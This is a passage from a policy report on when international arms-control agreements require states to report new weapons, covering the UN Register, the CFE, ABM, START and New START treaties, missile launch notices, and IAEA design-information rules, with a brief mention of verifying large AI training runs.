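If Canada volunteers nothing, the public has to wait until 2034 or 2035 for an official report of a vehicle that entered service in 2031. Reports under the Inter-American convention come much sooner, but they go only to governments in the Americas, so Russia would not receive them. If Russia were still a party to the CFE Treaty, it would first learn of the vehicle from the CFE notification.

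Chile's neighbours care more about when Chile can use the vehicle. The licence report of 31 May 2034 comes six months before the Chilean army takes over the vehicle, and every other report in the table that mentions Chile comes after the army has done so.

### Importers and producers

If Canada had not exported the vehicle, only the Inter-American convention would have required it to report it. Many producers have no such obligation, so they can build a new weapon for themselves without reporting it. When a state imports the same weapon, it reports the transfer, and the seller often does too.

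This can mislead people who use the Register to look for a dangerous build-up. Suppose two rivals each acquire 100 new tanks, one from a foreign supplier and the other from its own factory. The Register will show 100 tanks for the importer and possibly none for the producer, so the importer may seem to be arming alone. In 2016, United Nations experts described this unequal treatment as potentially "inherently discriminatory" and considered whether it was keeping some states from taking part.

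Their figures suggest how large the gap is. From 2012 to 2015, an average of 31 states a year reported exports and 27 reported imports, but only 10 reported procurement from domestic industry. Far fewer states make heavy weapons than buy them, so the numbers would differ even if every producer reported. But the number reporting domestic procurement had also fallen by about half, from an average of 21 in the preceding four years. UNODA estimates that the Register captures around 90% of the global arms trade by volume, but that estimate doesn't cover weapons that are never traded.

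The gap in export reporting is widest for new technology, because governments often equip their own forces before they export and may never export their most sensitive systems. The US Congress has barred foreign sales of the F-22 fighter since the late 1990s, so a register of trade alone would never have listed it.

Starting with trade still has advantages. A transfer has two parties whose reports can be compared, and exporting governments already keep licensing records. Only one state reports a domestic purchase, so checking it requires inspections, as under the CFE Treaty, or intelligence. Governments also tend to consider the size of their arsenals more sensitive than their sales.

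The Inter-American convention shows that states can agree on the same trigger for both kinds of purchase, at least where few of them make advanced weapons. Large producers would have to do much more under a worldwide version. According to a United Nations transcript, Russia told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that it was sceptical of attempts to expand the Register's scope, partly because states had used it for other purposes, such as defining arms embargoes.

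## Why research and development stays unreported

Governments could have extended any of these conventional-arms agreements to weapons still in development. The usual reasons against this are that only a fielded weapon threatens anyone, that research is hard to observe, that disclosure helps rivals, that civilian and military research overlap, and that many projects never produce a weapon. The strength of each reason depends on what a state would have to report. For example, a notice that a project exists reveals much less than a description of it.

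### Only fielded weapons threaten

Article III of the CFE Treaty lists seven exceptions. One covers weapons "used exclusively for the purposes of research and development", in the text published by the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office. Another covers weapons still in manufacture, including "manufacturing-related testing".

The exemption suits the treaty's purpose. According to the preamble, the parties wanted to eliminate the capability for surprise attack and large-scale offensives, and no army can mount either with a few test vehicles. The exemption is therefore safe only while the numbers stay small. The Federation of American Scientists' analysis of the clause, *Article III*, describes a hypothetical state that has kept about 50 research tanks for years and then claims the exemption for 500. Other parties could object that 500 did not fit its normal practice, and the state would have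 to prove that the exemption applied.

They could notice the increase because states still had to report some exempt weapons in the yearly information exchange. A count of test vehicles shows that a state is testing something, but not what it is testing. A drafter could ask for such a count today.

The parties had good reason to fear relabelling. After signing the treaty, the Soviet Union argued that tanks in its naval infantry, coastal defence and civil defence units did not count. The dispute delayed ratification for several months, until Moscow accepted legally binding statements that closed the loophole.

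This first reason is sound as a description of immediate danger, but it is a poorer guide to when other states need information. A neighbour that needs years to build a defence has to start before the weapon enters service.

### Research is hard to observe

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972, limited defences against long-range missiles. According to the U.S. Department of State's summary, it prohibited the "development, testing and deployment" of systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land vehicles. It did not prohibit research or define where research ended and development began. Each side monitored the other with its own satellites and other intelligence, without inspections.

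Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in 1972 that the ban on development began when a prototype or "breadboard" model (a rough working assembly of the parts) moved from the laboratory to field testing. He said verification had been an important consideration, because satellites and similar means could not reliably monitor laboratory work. He also said the Soviet delegation understood "development" in the same way.

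Under this definition, engineers could design a space-based interceptor and test its parts in a laboratory for years, but the first field test would breach the treaty. The treaty allowed states to develop fixed land-based systems but restricted where they could test them, so Soviet analysts knew where to look for American tests. The American ranges were White Sands in New Mexico and Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific, according to the Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative*.

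In 1985 the Reagan administration challenged the definition while pursuing the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to defend the United States against missiles, partly from space. The State Department's legal adviser concluded that the ABM Treaty banned deploying future space-based defences but not developing or testing them, and the national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, announced this on television. Reagan accepted the reading as law but said the United States would not act on it for the time being. This account comes from Phyllis Schlafly Eagles' *Gerard Smith's Efforts to Rewrite the ABM Treaty*, a partisan column that sided with the administration.

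The dispute arose because two provisions overlapped. One banned the development of anything space-based, while the other dealt with new types of component that might replace the launchers, interceptors and radars of 1972, and mentioned only deployment. A laser weapon in orbit would be both space-based and new. The administration's lawyers relied on the second provision, so they thought the United States could develop and test the laser, but Smith disagreed. The National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* also describes the treaty as banning the development of futuristic systems such as lasers, except for research and development on land-based ones.

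Congress refused to fund tests that went beyond what the narrow reading allowed. Even the Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence*, which argued for the broad reading, acknowledged that the administration had kept to the narrow one in practice and had worked mainly on conceptual designs and laboratory tests. The treaty ended after President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, according to the Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

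Both camps accepted that laboratory research was legal but disagreed about which technologies the ban on development covered. Smith's definition could not settle that dispute. A drafter who wants to use field testing as a trigger should define it in the agreement itself and state that the trigger applies to technologies that do not exist yet.

The verification problem is also less serious for a declaration than for a ban. A state that secretly breaks a ban may gain a forbidden weapon while its rival goes without. If a state omits a laboratory project from a declaration, its rivals are roughly as well off as they would be with no rule, unless the false declaration led them to take fewer precautions. A defector or a field test may also reveal the omission later, and the state will then have to explain it. Even an early declaration that nobody can check therefore provides some evidence, though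 it is weak.

### What disclosure gives away

A state that opens its weapons programmes to reassure a rival may also show the rival how to defeat it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) builds a theory on this trade-off between transparency and security. The theory is about agreements that limit arms, but much of it also applies to any declaration that other states want to verify.

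In one model of arms control, one state might arm in secret while another monitors it. An agreement requires monitoring that catches cheating often enough to deter it, but reveals so little else that the monitoring state would not do better by attacking or building up its own forces.

If we leave out the discounting of future gains, the first condition is

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

where

- λ is the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon
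- τ is the chance that monitors detect work that has not yet succeeded
- S is the benefit of the agreement, which the cheat stands to lose
- G is the gain from having the weapon, compared with being caught and punished
- k is the cost of the work

The left-hand side is the expected loss from cheating, because the agreement ends when monitors detect the work or when the finished weapon appears. The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat.

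With invented values of λ = 0.1, S = 10, G = 50 and k = 1, the temptation is 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4 and the expected loss is 1 + 9τ, so monitors need to detect at least a third of secret efforts. If the state's engineers get better and λ rises to 0.15, the temptation rises to 6.5 and monitors need to detect about 59%. If any monitoring good enough to detect more than 50% would also reveal enough about the state's bases to make attacking them attractive, a detection rate between 33% and 50% will support an agreement in the first case, but no rate will in the second.

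Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, states could always find a level of monitoring that supports a deal. They test the theory on three periods.

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that hid the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had already infiltrated inspection teams, so thorough inspections would have shown the United States how to help overthrow the government.

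Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its land and air forces because they would have exposed how low its stocks of war material had fallen. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard". If the shortage had been exposed, France might have doubted Britain's promise to defend it. The same governments did agree to limit large warships, which took years to build in shipyards that foreign agents could watch.

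In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile facilities anywhere, at any time, then realised it could not accept such inspections itself. It later proposed inspecting a single production plant, with a sensor that would identify a banned missile leaving the plant without revealing the design of permitted ones. The two sides signed a treaty in 1987.

The British evidence is especially good because the Admiralty recorded its fears at the time. Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races in their three cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the cases matter, but the figure doesn't measure how much of that spending the trade-off caused.

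Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that governments also negotiate for advantage, and that the Nixon administration did so over the ABM Treaty while pursuing other aims. If that is right, a state with a technological lead might keep research out of an agreement to stay ahead. Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, doubts that governments have enough political momentum to start talks, even before they have to balance inspection with security. Vaynman's recent book, according to the New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leadership, can make agreements between adversaries possible.

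The political scientist Nancy Gallagher argues that what counts as "adequate" verification is partly a political judgement. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an article on verifying AI agreements, gives the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963 as an example. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, but no seismologist had calculated either number. In the model's terms, governments disagree about how large τ has to be, and opponents of an agreement can always ask for more.

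In these accounts, the trade-off is one of several causes, and *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) notes that its severity varies from case to case. It is probably most severe during development, when a rival still has time to copy a design or prepare a countermeasure. Coe and Vaynman cite research showing that a state may conceal its strength for this reason even at the risk of war.

The content of the declaration makes a large difference, though. If a state announces only that it has started to develop a missile with a range of 2,000 km, its rivals learn that they may need better defences, but not how the missile finds its target or where its weak points are. The trade-off is a good argument against detailed early declarations and laboratory inspections. It is a much weaker argument against a brief notice, although other states will find such a notice hard to check.

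An independent body could keep the details confidential and tell other states only whether a declaration was accurate. Coe and Vaynman suggest such a body for arms control generally, but a state might not trust it, given the CIA's use of the Iraq inspections.

### Civilian and military research overlap

Many laboratories and factories serve both civilian and military customers, so states would probably dispute what a rule limited to "military research" covers. Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe, whose work Daley applies to AI, consider both how easily an outsider can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and how widely the armed forces and the economy use it, which they call integration. Outsiders need closer inspections when the uses are hard to tell apart, and those inspections expose more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used.

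| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles in silos: the superpowers agreed limits in 1972 and checked them by satellite | Large warships and tanks: states agreed limits, with intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear material: states accepted intrusive inspections | Biotechnology and anti-satellite weapons: states have agreed no verified limits |

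A technology can move between these groups. In 1964 the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its space programme and its long-range missiles. The United States wanted to inspect both, and talks on freezing missile numbers failed. By the early 1970s Soviet missiles stood in silos while space rockets flew from well-known launch pads, and the United States no longer insisted on inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute the later agreement to better satellites, but the satellites improved within a few years of the missiles' separation from the space programme, so it is hard to tell which change mattered more.

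Anti-satellite weapons became harder to control because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it. During talks in the late 1970s, the Soviet Union wanted to list the American space shuttle as a banned weapon, and the United States could not find an acceptable way to prove that the shuttle was not one.

Technology only partly explains why research and development stays unreported. Daley notes that talks on verifying the ban on biological weapons also broke down over commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls. Inspections can benefit the state that accepts them. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal their nuclear industry's secrets, but they saw that inspections would show Moscow the country was not building a bomb.

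Military and civilian work are harder to tell apart during research than once a weapon is finished. An inspector can recognise a tank by its gun and armour, but a new engine or a strain of bacteria may show no sign of its purpose. Some nuclear and biological rules avoid this problem by requiring states to report an activity whatever its purpose, but this creates more paperwork for civilian laboratories and exposes more commercial secrets.

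Daley sees large AI training runs as an intermediate case. The computing centres are fairly visible because they are physical installations that use a lot of power. But the same chips may run a commercial chatbot and do work for an intelligence agency on the same day. A monitor checking the size of a run could also learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do national security work.

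### Many projects come to nothing

If states had to report weapons at the start of development, they would declare some that never enter service, such as Boeing's losing design in the F-35 competition. Suppose a state declares ten projects and later cancels six. A rival that begins countermeasures to all ten will waste its work on those six, and it may also conclude that the state is arming much faster than it is.

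Weapons projects change during development, as the F-35's planned numbers and dates did. If a state declares a weapon early and the finished version differs, other states may suspect deception.

A duty to update declarations would deal with much of this. Each year the state could report whether the project was continuing, had changed or had ended. Reporting that a project had ended may be the most valuable, because other states can go on reacting to it after work has stopped. American intelligence agencies concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing weapons of mass destruction. By 2002, according to Coe and Vaynman, this conclusion rested almost entirely on presumption. Iraq was good at concealment, so the lack of direct evidence did not reassure the agencies, and the United States invaded in 2003.

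Iraq's denials had not convinced Washington, and a cancellation notice without access to the sites probably wouldn't have either. Iraq also planned to resume its programmes once sanctions ended. A state that reports a cancellation may need to show that it has dismissed the staff or dismantled the equipment, which again raises the trade-off between transparency and security.

### The case for earlier reports

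A state that reports a weapon at entry into service has already paid to develop it. Suppose two rivals each spend €500 million a year for twelve years on similar missiles. If they declare the projects at the start and agree to stop after two years, together they save €10 billion. If they wait until deployment, they will have spent €12 billion between them, and each will have trained units and a manufacturer with an interest in keeping the weapon.

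Until a state reports a programme, its rivals also react to guesses about it. Soviet officials feared that the space shuttle could drop a nuclear weapon on Moscow, although the United States regarded it as a civilian vehicle. The shuttle was hardly a secret, so openness does not always prevent such fears, but secrecy leaves more room for them. Ellen Tauscher, then the US under secretary of state for arms control, said in a speech quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation that "transparency and security can go together", whereas secrecy can lead to miscalculation. The Center's examples, the size of the American nuclear stockpile and data exchanges under the New START treaty, both concern existing weapons, so they don't show that disclosing research is equally safe.

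Timing may matter more for AI. Daley argues that a regime provides "information, not a warning" if it detects a prohibited training run only after the developer has trained and copied the model.

An early declaration can also start the race it was meant to prevent. A government that hears of a rival's new project may fund its own, even if the rival's project would have failed. The state that is ahead may also see little benefit in declaring its work. Daley thinks an exchange of early warnings is plausible if both sides expect development to continue and neither expects a small lead to last. If one side believes a large lead would be permanent and decisive, it has good reason to stay silent. A state developing a conventional weapon whose value depends on surprise probably has good reason to stay silent too.

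### Proposals at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution *Military research and development* (1982) by 137 votes to none, with eight abstentions. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Group of governmental experts to carry out a comprehensive study* (1983) shows that a group of government experts was working on a comprehensive study of the military use of research and development the following year. No general duty to declare military research projects followed.

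The broadest opportunity to include research and development in reporting came in 1992, when the UN Disarmament Commission adopted guidelines on "objective information on military matters". Under the guidelines, printed in the United Nations (1992) disarmament yearbook, "any field of military activity" could be considered for disclosure. The states with the largest and most sophisticated arsenals, which also do much of the world's military research, have a special responsibility. But openness should also take account of states' legitimate security needs, so a government can withhold almost anything.

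The recommendations are narrower than the principles. Under paragraph 13, states should be more open about nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, transfers of high technology with military uses, arms imports and exports, military holdings, domestic procurement and related policies. Research and development is not on the list. The paragraph would cover a project only if it fell under one of the listed headings, for example because the state sold the technology abroad.

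The UN General Assembly endorsed the guidelines that year (*Review of the implementation of the recommendations and decisions*, 1992). They remained recommendations, with no deadline, form or trigger for reporting a project.

The Conference on Disarmament, the UN-linked negotiating forum in Geneva, held five informal meetings on transparency in armaments in June 1992. Some delegations wanted states to report transfers of know-how and technical services as well as weapons. Others wanted reporting of holdings and domestic production to stay voluntary. The delegations stressed that transfers of high technology were sensitive and should be treated differently from conventional weapons. They postponed until 1993 the decision on how to organise further work.

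The guidelines did support one existing way of reporting research, though states report only how much they spend on it. Paragraph 11 recommends that states continue to use the UN's standard form for military spending, which Vienna Document states also use to report their budgets.

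## Reporting prototypes and flight tests in nuclear arms treaties

Two treaties between Washington and Moscow required each side to report a new missile after it had been designed but before it was ready for use. The first, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), was signed in 1991 and was in force from December 1994 to December 2009. Its successor, New START, took effect in February 2011 and expired on 5 February 2026. Both limited land-based intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers. New START limited each side to a combined total of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and to 1,550 deployed warheads.

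The treaties required states to report missiles under test early but counted them toward the limits only later, using two defined terms, "prototype" and "new type". Counting a missile from its first flight would have used up part of a state's allowance on a design that might fail. But if states had reported missiles only at deployment, the other side would have learned of them too late to plan.

### What made a missile new

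A missile counted as a new type if it differed from every type already declared in at least one listed respect. The START column below comes from the U.S. State Department's *Terms and Their Definitions*, and the New START column comes from *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, in which the U.S. government explained the later treaty to the Senate.

| Feature | START | New START |
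|---|---|---|
| Number of stages | Any change | Any change |
| Type of propellant in any stage | Any change | Any change |
| Length of the missile without its front section, or of the first stage | 10% or more | More than 3% |
| Diameter of the first stage | 5% or more | More than 3% |
| Launch weight | 10% or more | Not used |
| Throw-weight (the payload a missile can carry) | 21% more, if the first stage's length also changes by 5% or more | Not used |

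If a state lengthens a missile's 8-metre first stage by 40 centimetres, or 5%, and changes nothing else, the missile is a new type under New START but not under START. If the state instead keeps every dimension and makes the missile 12% heavier, it is a new type under START but not under New START.

New START's negotiators chose 3% because inspectors' measurements could be off by about that much. A state therefore had less room to choose its own label than the Vienna Document allows. But the test covered only what an inspector could measure or count, so a missile with an old booster and a new guidance system or warhead remained an existing type.

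A prototype was a missile of a new type at an early stage of development. Under both START and New START, it stopped being a prototype after twenty test flights or once the state had deployed a launcher for it. Under START, it also stopped being one once the state had accepted that it counted for warheads and throw-weight. According to the American analysis of New START, the category let each side change or cancel a programme before the missile counted towards the main limits. In return, neither side could keep prototypes at submarine bases or at the maintenance facilities of missile bases, where crews might have readied them for use.

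Russia declared its RS-24 missile as a prototype under START, then listed it as an existing type when signing New START in 2010.

### From the factory to deployment

START required states to report a missile's first prototype before it left the production plant. The U.S. State Department's *Protocol on Notifications Relating to the Treaty* set the minimum notice at 48 hours. The notice named the plant and gave the missile's length, diameter, launch weight and calculated throw-weight at a set range, which was 11,000 km for a land-based missile. If the plant was new to the other side, the state had to report its location 90 days before the first missile left it.

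The state then gave notice of each test flight, including the radio frequencies on which the missile would send its telemetry, the measurements engineers use to monitor a flight. At least seven days before the eighth flight, the state reported the greatest throw-weight demonstrated in the first seven flights.

The state then had to declare the missile a new type within five days of the twentieth flight or at least 30 days before the first deployment, whichever came earlier. The notice set a place and date, 15 to 30 days later, for an exhibition where the other side could examine the missile.

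A hypothetical missile shows how much warning each step gave. Its first prototype leaves the factory on 1 March 2031 and first flies on 1 June that year. The eighth flight is on 1 June 2033, and the state deploys the missile on 1 December 2035, after fourteen flights. The table assumes the state reports as late as the rules allow.

| Report | Date | Warning time |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype about to leave the factory | 27 February 2031 | 4 years 9 months |
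| First flight | 31 May 2031 | 4 years 6 months |
| Throw-weight, before the eighth flight | 25 May 2033 | 2 years 6 months |
| Declaration as a new type | 1 November 2035 | 30 days |
| Exhibition | 16 November to 1 December 2035 | 0 to 15 days |

The early notices gave years of warning and included some of the missile's dimensions. Other parties could see the missile only at the very end, when its design could no longer change. This order roughly fits the trade-off between transparency and security, and a drafter could use it with different intervals.

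When a state stopped developing a missile and did not intend to deploy it, START also required the state to report this and to say how many prototypes still existed. The other side could check that number against the earlier notices, which made the report more credible than a bare statement that the project had ended.

The reporting process for bombers was shorter. The state reported the first aircraft of a new type within five days after it left the assembly building, and again within five days after it arrived at its first air base. The exhibition took place 15 to 30 days after the second notice, so the other side might not see the bomber until five weeks after it reached the base.

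New START kept the main reporting steps but required less detail. A state reported when the first prototype arrived at a declared site, when the prototype became a new type (after the twentieth flight or 30 days before deployment), and when it decided to stop development. It also gave 48 hours' notice before any solid-fuelled missile left a factory, which helped the other side's satellites track the missile. The treaty reduced the exchange of telemetry to at most five launches a year, by mutual agreement.

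### Why flight tests suit a reporting rule

Other states can observe a long-range missile test because infrared satellites detect the launch and radars on ships and on land track the missile for thousands of kilometres. A state therefore runs a high risk of exposure if it fails to report a flight test, but not if it fails to report a laboratory project. The American negotiators of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty chose field testing as their dividing line for much the same reason.

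Both treaties also protected each side's ability to observe the other from outside. Under Article X of New START, printed in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), neither side could interfere with the other's satellites or conceal missiles and launchers at test ranges, though each could still cover equipment at its missile bases.

A developer can't easily avoid the reporting trigger by skipping flight tests. A design that fails three times in ten will still pass three tests in a row 34% of the time (0.7³), so three successes are weak evidence that it is reliable. The chance of it passing eight in a row is only about 6% (0.7⁸). A government that wants to rely on a missile in a nuclear war therefore has good reason to fly it repeatedly, and each flight gives other states another chance to notice.

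START also used flight tests to settle disputed facts, so nobody had to prove what a missile's owner intended. According to the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty*, each missile of a new type counted as carrying the largest number of re-entry vehicles (the parts that bring warheads down through the atmosphere) that any missile of that type had carried in flight. If one flew with six, all counted as having six. A single flight from a mobile launcher was enough to class the whole type as mobile.

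Tying reporting to the first flight has weaknesses. That flight comes years after the decision to start a programme, so the state may already have spent most of the design money. A new component can fly on an old rocket, and from a distance the launch may look like routine practice. The argument also depends on the physics of long-range rockets. Low-flying cruise missiles are harder to track, and an underwater vehicle may leave nothing for a satellite to detect.

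### Launch notices under the Hague Code of Conduct

The Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation extends launch notices well beyond the two largest nuclear powers. States adopted it in November 2002, and more than 140 have since joined. Like the Vienna Document, it is politically binding, and it sets no limits on missile numbers. Each member agrees to file a yearly outline of its missile and space-launch policies and to notify the others before launching a ballistic missile or space rocket. Austria runs the notification system.

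A notice gives the rocket's general class, the launch window, the launch area and the planned direction, but it need not identify a new design. Covering space rockets as well as missiles makes the code more useful, because a state can learn much about long-range missiles by launching satellites. If the code covered only missiles, a state might also call a missile test a space launch to avoid giving notice.

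Compliance has been mixed. The United States did not send launch notices in the code's early years, and Russia suspended its own from the start of 2008, partly in response. In 2010 the United States announced that it would begin to report most of its launches, including a majority, but not all, of its long-range missile tests. Only members can see the notices, which are kept on a restricted website, so outsiders can't work out how many launches each state failed to report.

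Non-membership is a larger problem for the Hague Code of Conduct than late reporting. India joined in 2016, but China, Pakistan, Iran, Israel and North Korea have stayed out. The Code also sets no minimum missile range. Read literally, it would cover every short-range ballistic missile that Russia has fired at Ukraine, but Russia plainly does not apply it that way.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of launches of intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles. India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to give at least three days' notice of ballistic missile tests, although no treaty limits their arsenals. Rivals can agree on notice more easily than on limits because both sides benefit directly from not having a test mistaken for an attack.

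### Avangard and Sarmat

On 1 March 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented several new nuclear weapons in a speech to Russia's parliament. One was Avangard, a glide vehicle. A rocket carries it to the edge of space, and it then manoeuvres through the upper atmosphere at very high speed. Avangard was probably the most novel weapon that either side deployed under New START, but the missile carrying it didn't count as a new type under the treaty.

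Vaddi (2019), in *Bringing Russia's New Nuclear Weapons Into New START*, pointed out that Russia planned to put Avangard on the new Sarmat and on the SS-19, an old missile that the treaty already listed as the RS-18. The glider met the definition of a re-entry vehicle because it could survive the return through the atmosphere and deliver a weapon, so each deployed Avangard would count as a warhead. If Russia had built a booster used only for gliders, it could have argued that the combination was not a ballistic missile, because the treaties defined a ballistic missile by its path over most of its flight.

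Russia showed Avangard to American inspectors on 24–26 November 2019 and announced that the first regiment had gone on combat duty on 27 December, 31 days after the visit ended. The inspectors could examine the weapon before it entered service, but Russian officers could not do the same with the F-35. Most of the public warning about Avangard, however, came from Putin, who wanted the weapon noticed and had given his speech almost 22 months before deployment.

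Sarmat, a heavy missile meant to replace the RS-20, raised no such problem of definition because both governments accepted that it would fall under the treaty as an intercontinental missile. Russia first flew it on 20 April 2022, two months into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when a surprise launch could have caused alarm. The Pentagon confirmed that Moscow had given proper notice under New START.

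The later steps never applied, because Russia suspended the treaty ten months after that flight. Because Sarmat was still far short of twenty tests, its declaration as a new type would have been due 30 days before deployment, but the deployment date turned out to be hard to establish. In September 2023 the head of Russia's space agency announced that Sarmat was on combat duty, but in October 2025 Putin said that it was not yet. Western governments could see that it had flown, and could see signs of reported failures, such as a large crater at the test silo in satellite images from September 2024, but they had no comparable sign of when a working missile joined the force.

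### The clause on new kinds of weapon

Putin's 2018 speech also covered Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile with, in principle, almost unlimited range, and Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater vehicle designed to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. Neither was a ballistic missile or a bomber, so the treaty could apply to them only through its clause on "new kinds" of strategic offensive arms, meaning long-range weapons outside all the treaty's existing categories.

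START required the developer of a new kind of weapon to describe it and give the date of its first flight test within 30 days of that test, unless the two sides had already raised the weapon in their joint commission. New START dropped this duty and left it to the other party to act. Under Article V, a party that believed a new kind of weapon was emerging had "the right to raise the question" in the new Bilateral Consultative Commission.

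Putin said in his speech that Russia had successfully launched Burevestnik in late 2017. New START did not require Russia to report such a launch. START's rule would have required a report by 30 January 2018, a month before the speech, even if the first test had taken place on the last day of 2017.

The two governments had disagreed about the clause from the beginning, but in 2010 it was Russia that was worried, about American plans for non-nuclear weapons that could strike anywhere within an hour. The United States accepted that conventional warheads on its ballistic missiles would count towards the limits, as the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* notes. It did not accept that other long-range conventional weapons would count, such as gliders that fell outside the treaty's definitions, and it said during the talks that it would not regard these as new kinds of strategic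 offensive arms.

They also differed on timing. *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* gives the American view that a state deploying a disputed weapon had to try to resolve the matter in the commission, but did not have to delay deployment in the meantime. The question could therefore be raised during development and still be open after the weapon entered service. Russia's ratification law of January 2011 said instead that the commission should settle whether the treaty applied to a new kind of weapon before anyone deployed it. Neither side read the clause as requiring a report when the weapon first flew.

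After 2018, each side had reason to regret its earlier position. American officials had told the Senate in 2010 that a new kind of strategic offensive arm must be nuclear-armed, have strategic range and not already be covered by the treaty. Burevestnik and Poseidon appear to meet all three conditions, but the United States had also argued that a dispute need not delay deployment. Russian officials now maintained that the two weapons fell into none of the treaty's categories and that limiting them would require a separate negotiation. This is hard to reconcile with the clause, which existed for weapons outside those categories. But the clause gave only a right to discuss such weapons, and Russia could do so indefinitely without agreeing.

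Vaddi, who had served on the American delegation to the commission, proposed in 2019 that Russia report tests, production and deployment of its new weapons, and that the United States do the same for any comparable systems. This would have restored something like the START rule and gone further. To settle a dispute over Kinzhal, an air-launched missile, Vaddi suggested that if Russia tested it on the Backfire bomber, Washington should announce that it would treat the Backfire as a heavy bomber under the treaty. The two sides extended New START in 2021 without changing its text.

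Vaddi did not consider Poseidon and Burevestnik urgent because neither was likely to be deployed while the treaty was in force, even if the treaty was extended. That forecast was correct, but it also shows a problem with a clause about "emerging" weapons. Governments have more pressing business while a weapon is far from deployment, and the treaty may have ended by the time deployment is close.

In October 2025, with just over three months of New START left, Russia announced tests of Burevestnik and Poseidon. General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff, reported that Burevestnik had flown 14,000 km in about 15 hours on 21 October. Norway's military intelligence service confirmed a launch from the Arctic archipelago of Novaya Zemlya. On 29 October Putin said that Poseidon had run on its nuclear power unit the day before, a claim that is much harder to check from outside. The launch-notice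 agreements didn't apply to either test, because the 1988 agreement covers only ballistic missiles and the Hague Code covers only ballistic missiles and space rockets.

A day after Putin's statement, President Donald Trump wrote that he had ordered the United States to test its nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" because of other countries' testing programmes. The Kremlin replied that Russia had tested delivery systems and had not set off a nuclear explosion. It isn't clear that Trump had confused delivery-system tests with nuclear explosions, but an agreed notice describing each test would have left less doubt.

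### What ended on 5 February 2026

Much of the reporting had ended three years before New START expired. Russia stopped sending notices when its suspension of the treaty took effect on 28 February 2023. The United States, which considered the suspension legally invalid, responded by withholding most of its own notices from 1 June. Expiry ended the underlying obligations: the limits, the inspections and exhibitions, the notices on prototypes and new types, the right to raise new kinds of arms in the commission, and the bans on interfering with satellites and on concealment at test ranges.

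No successor treaty has entered into force. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the main numerical limits for one more year if the United States did the same. The offer did not include notices or inspections, so each side would have had to estimate the other's numbers from its own intelligence. On 6 February 2026 the United States told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that prolonging the treaty would not have served its interests and that Trump wanted a better agreement. Its reasons, according to the statement in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, included China's growing arsenal, as well as nuclear systems "unconstrained by New START's terms", a description that fits Burevestnik and Poseidon well.

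The 1988 agreement on launch notices is separate from New START and did not expire with it. Both governments said in 2023 that they would keep applying it. Each notice gives the planned launch date, the launch area and the expected impact area. The United States should therefore still receive advance notice of Sarmat launches, but Russia no longer has to report that it has deployed one of the missiles.

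## Reporting from the decision to build or during research

START required the first notice of a new missile when a prototype was about to leave the factory. Some other agreements require earlier reports. Nuclear safeguards cover a plant from the decision to build it, and a supplementary agreement covers some nuclear research. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention report on biodefence research every year. In the 1930s several naval powers told each other about warships before laying the keels.

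### Two versions of Code 3.1

States without nuclear weapons that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) must accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons. Each state's safeguards agreement sets out its general duties, with detailed procedures in a separate document called the Subsidiary Arrangements. Code 3.1 of that document specifies when the state must send the IAEA design information on a new plant.

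The 1976 version required the information "normally" no later than 180 days before the plant was scheduled to first receive nuclear material. The modified version requires it as soon as the state decides to build the plant or authorises construction, whichever comes first. The state then adds detail as the design develops.

The IAEA began asking states to accept the modified version in 1992 (Ford 2012, *Iran, Nonproliferation, and the IAEA*). Six months had proved too short for inspectors to plan how they would monitor a plant (Acton 2009, *Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility*). The old rule also had a loophole that let a state finish an enrichment plant, leave it empty and report nothing, as long as it had no plans to bring in uranium within 180 days. Ford suspects that Iran later wanted to keep that option open.

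### Natanz, and Iran's change of mind

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed that Iran had built nuclear sites without telling the IAEA, including an enrichment plant at Natanz. The United States already knew of at least some of this work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019). Plants like the one at Natanz use centrifuges to raise the share of uranium-235 and can produce either reactor fuel or material for a bomb.

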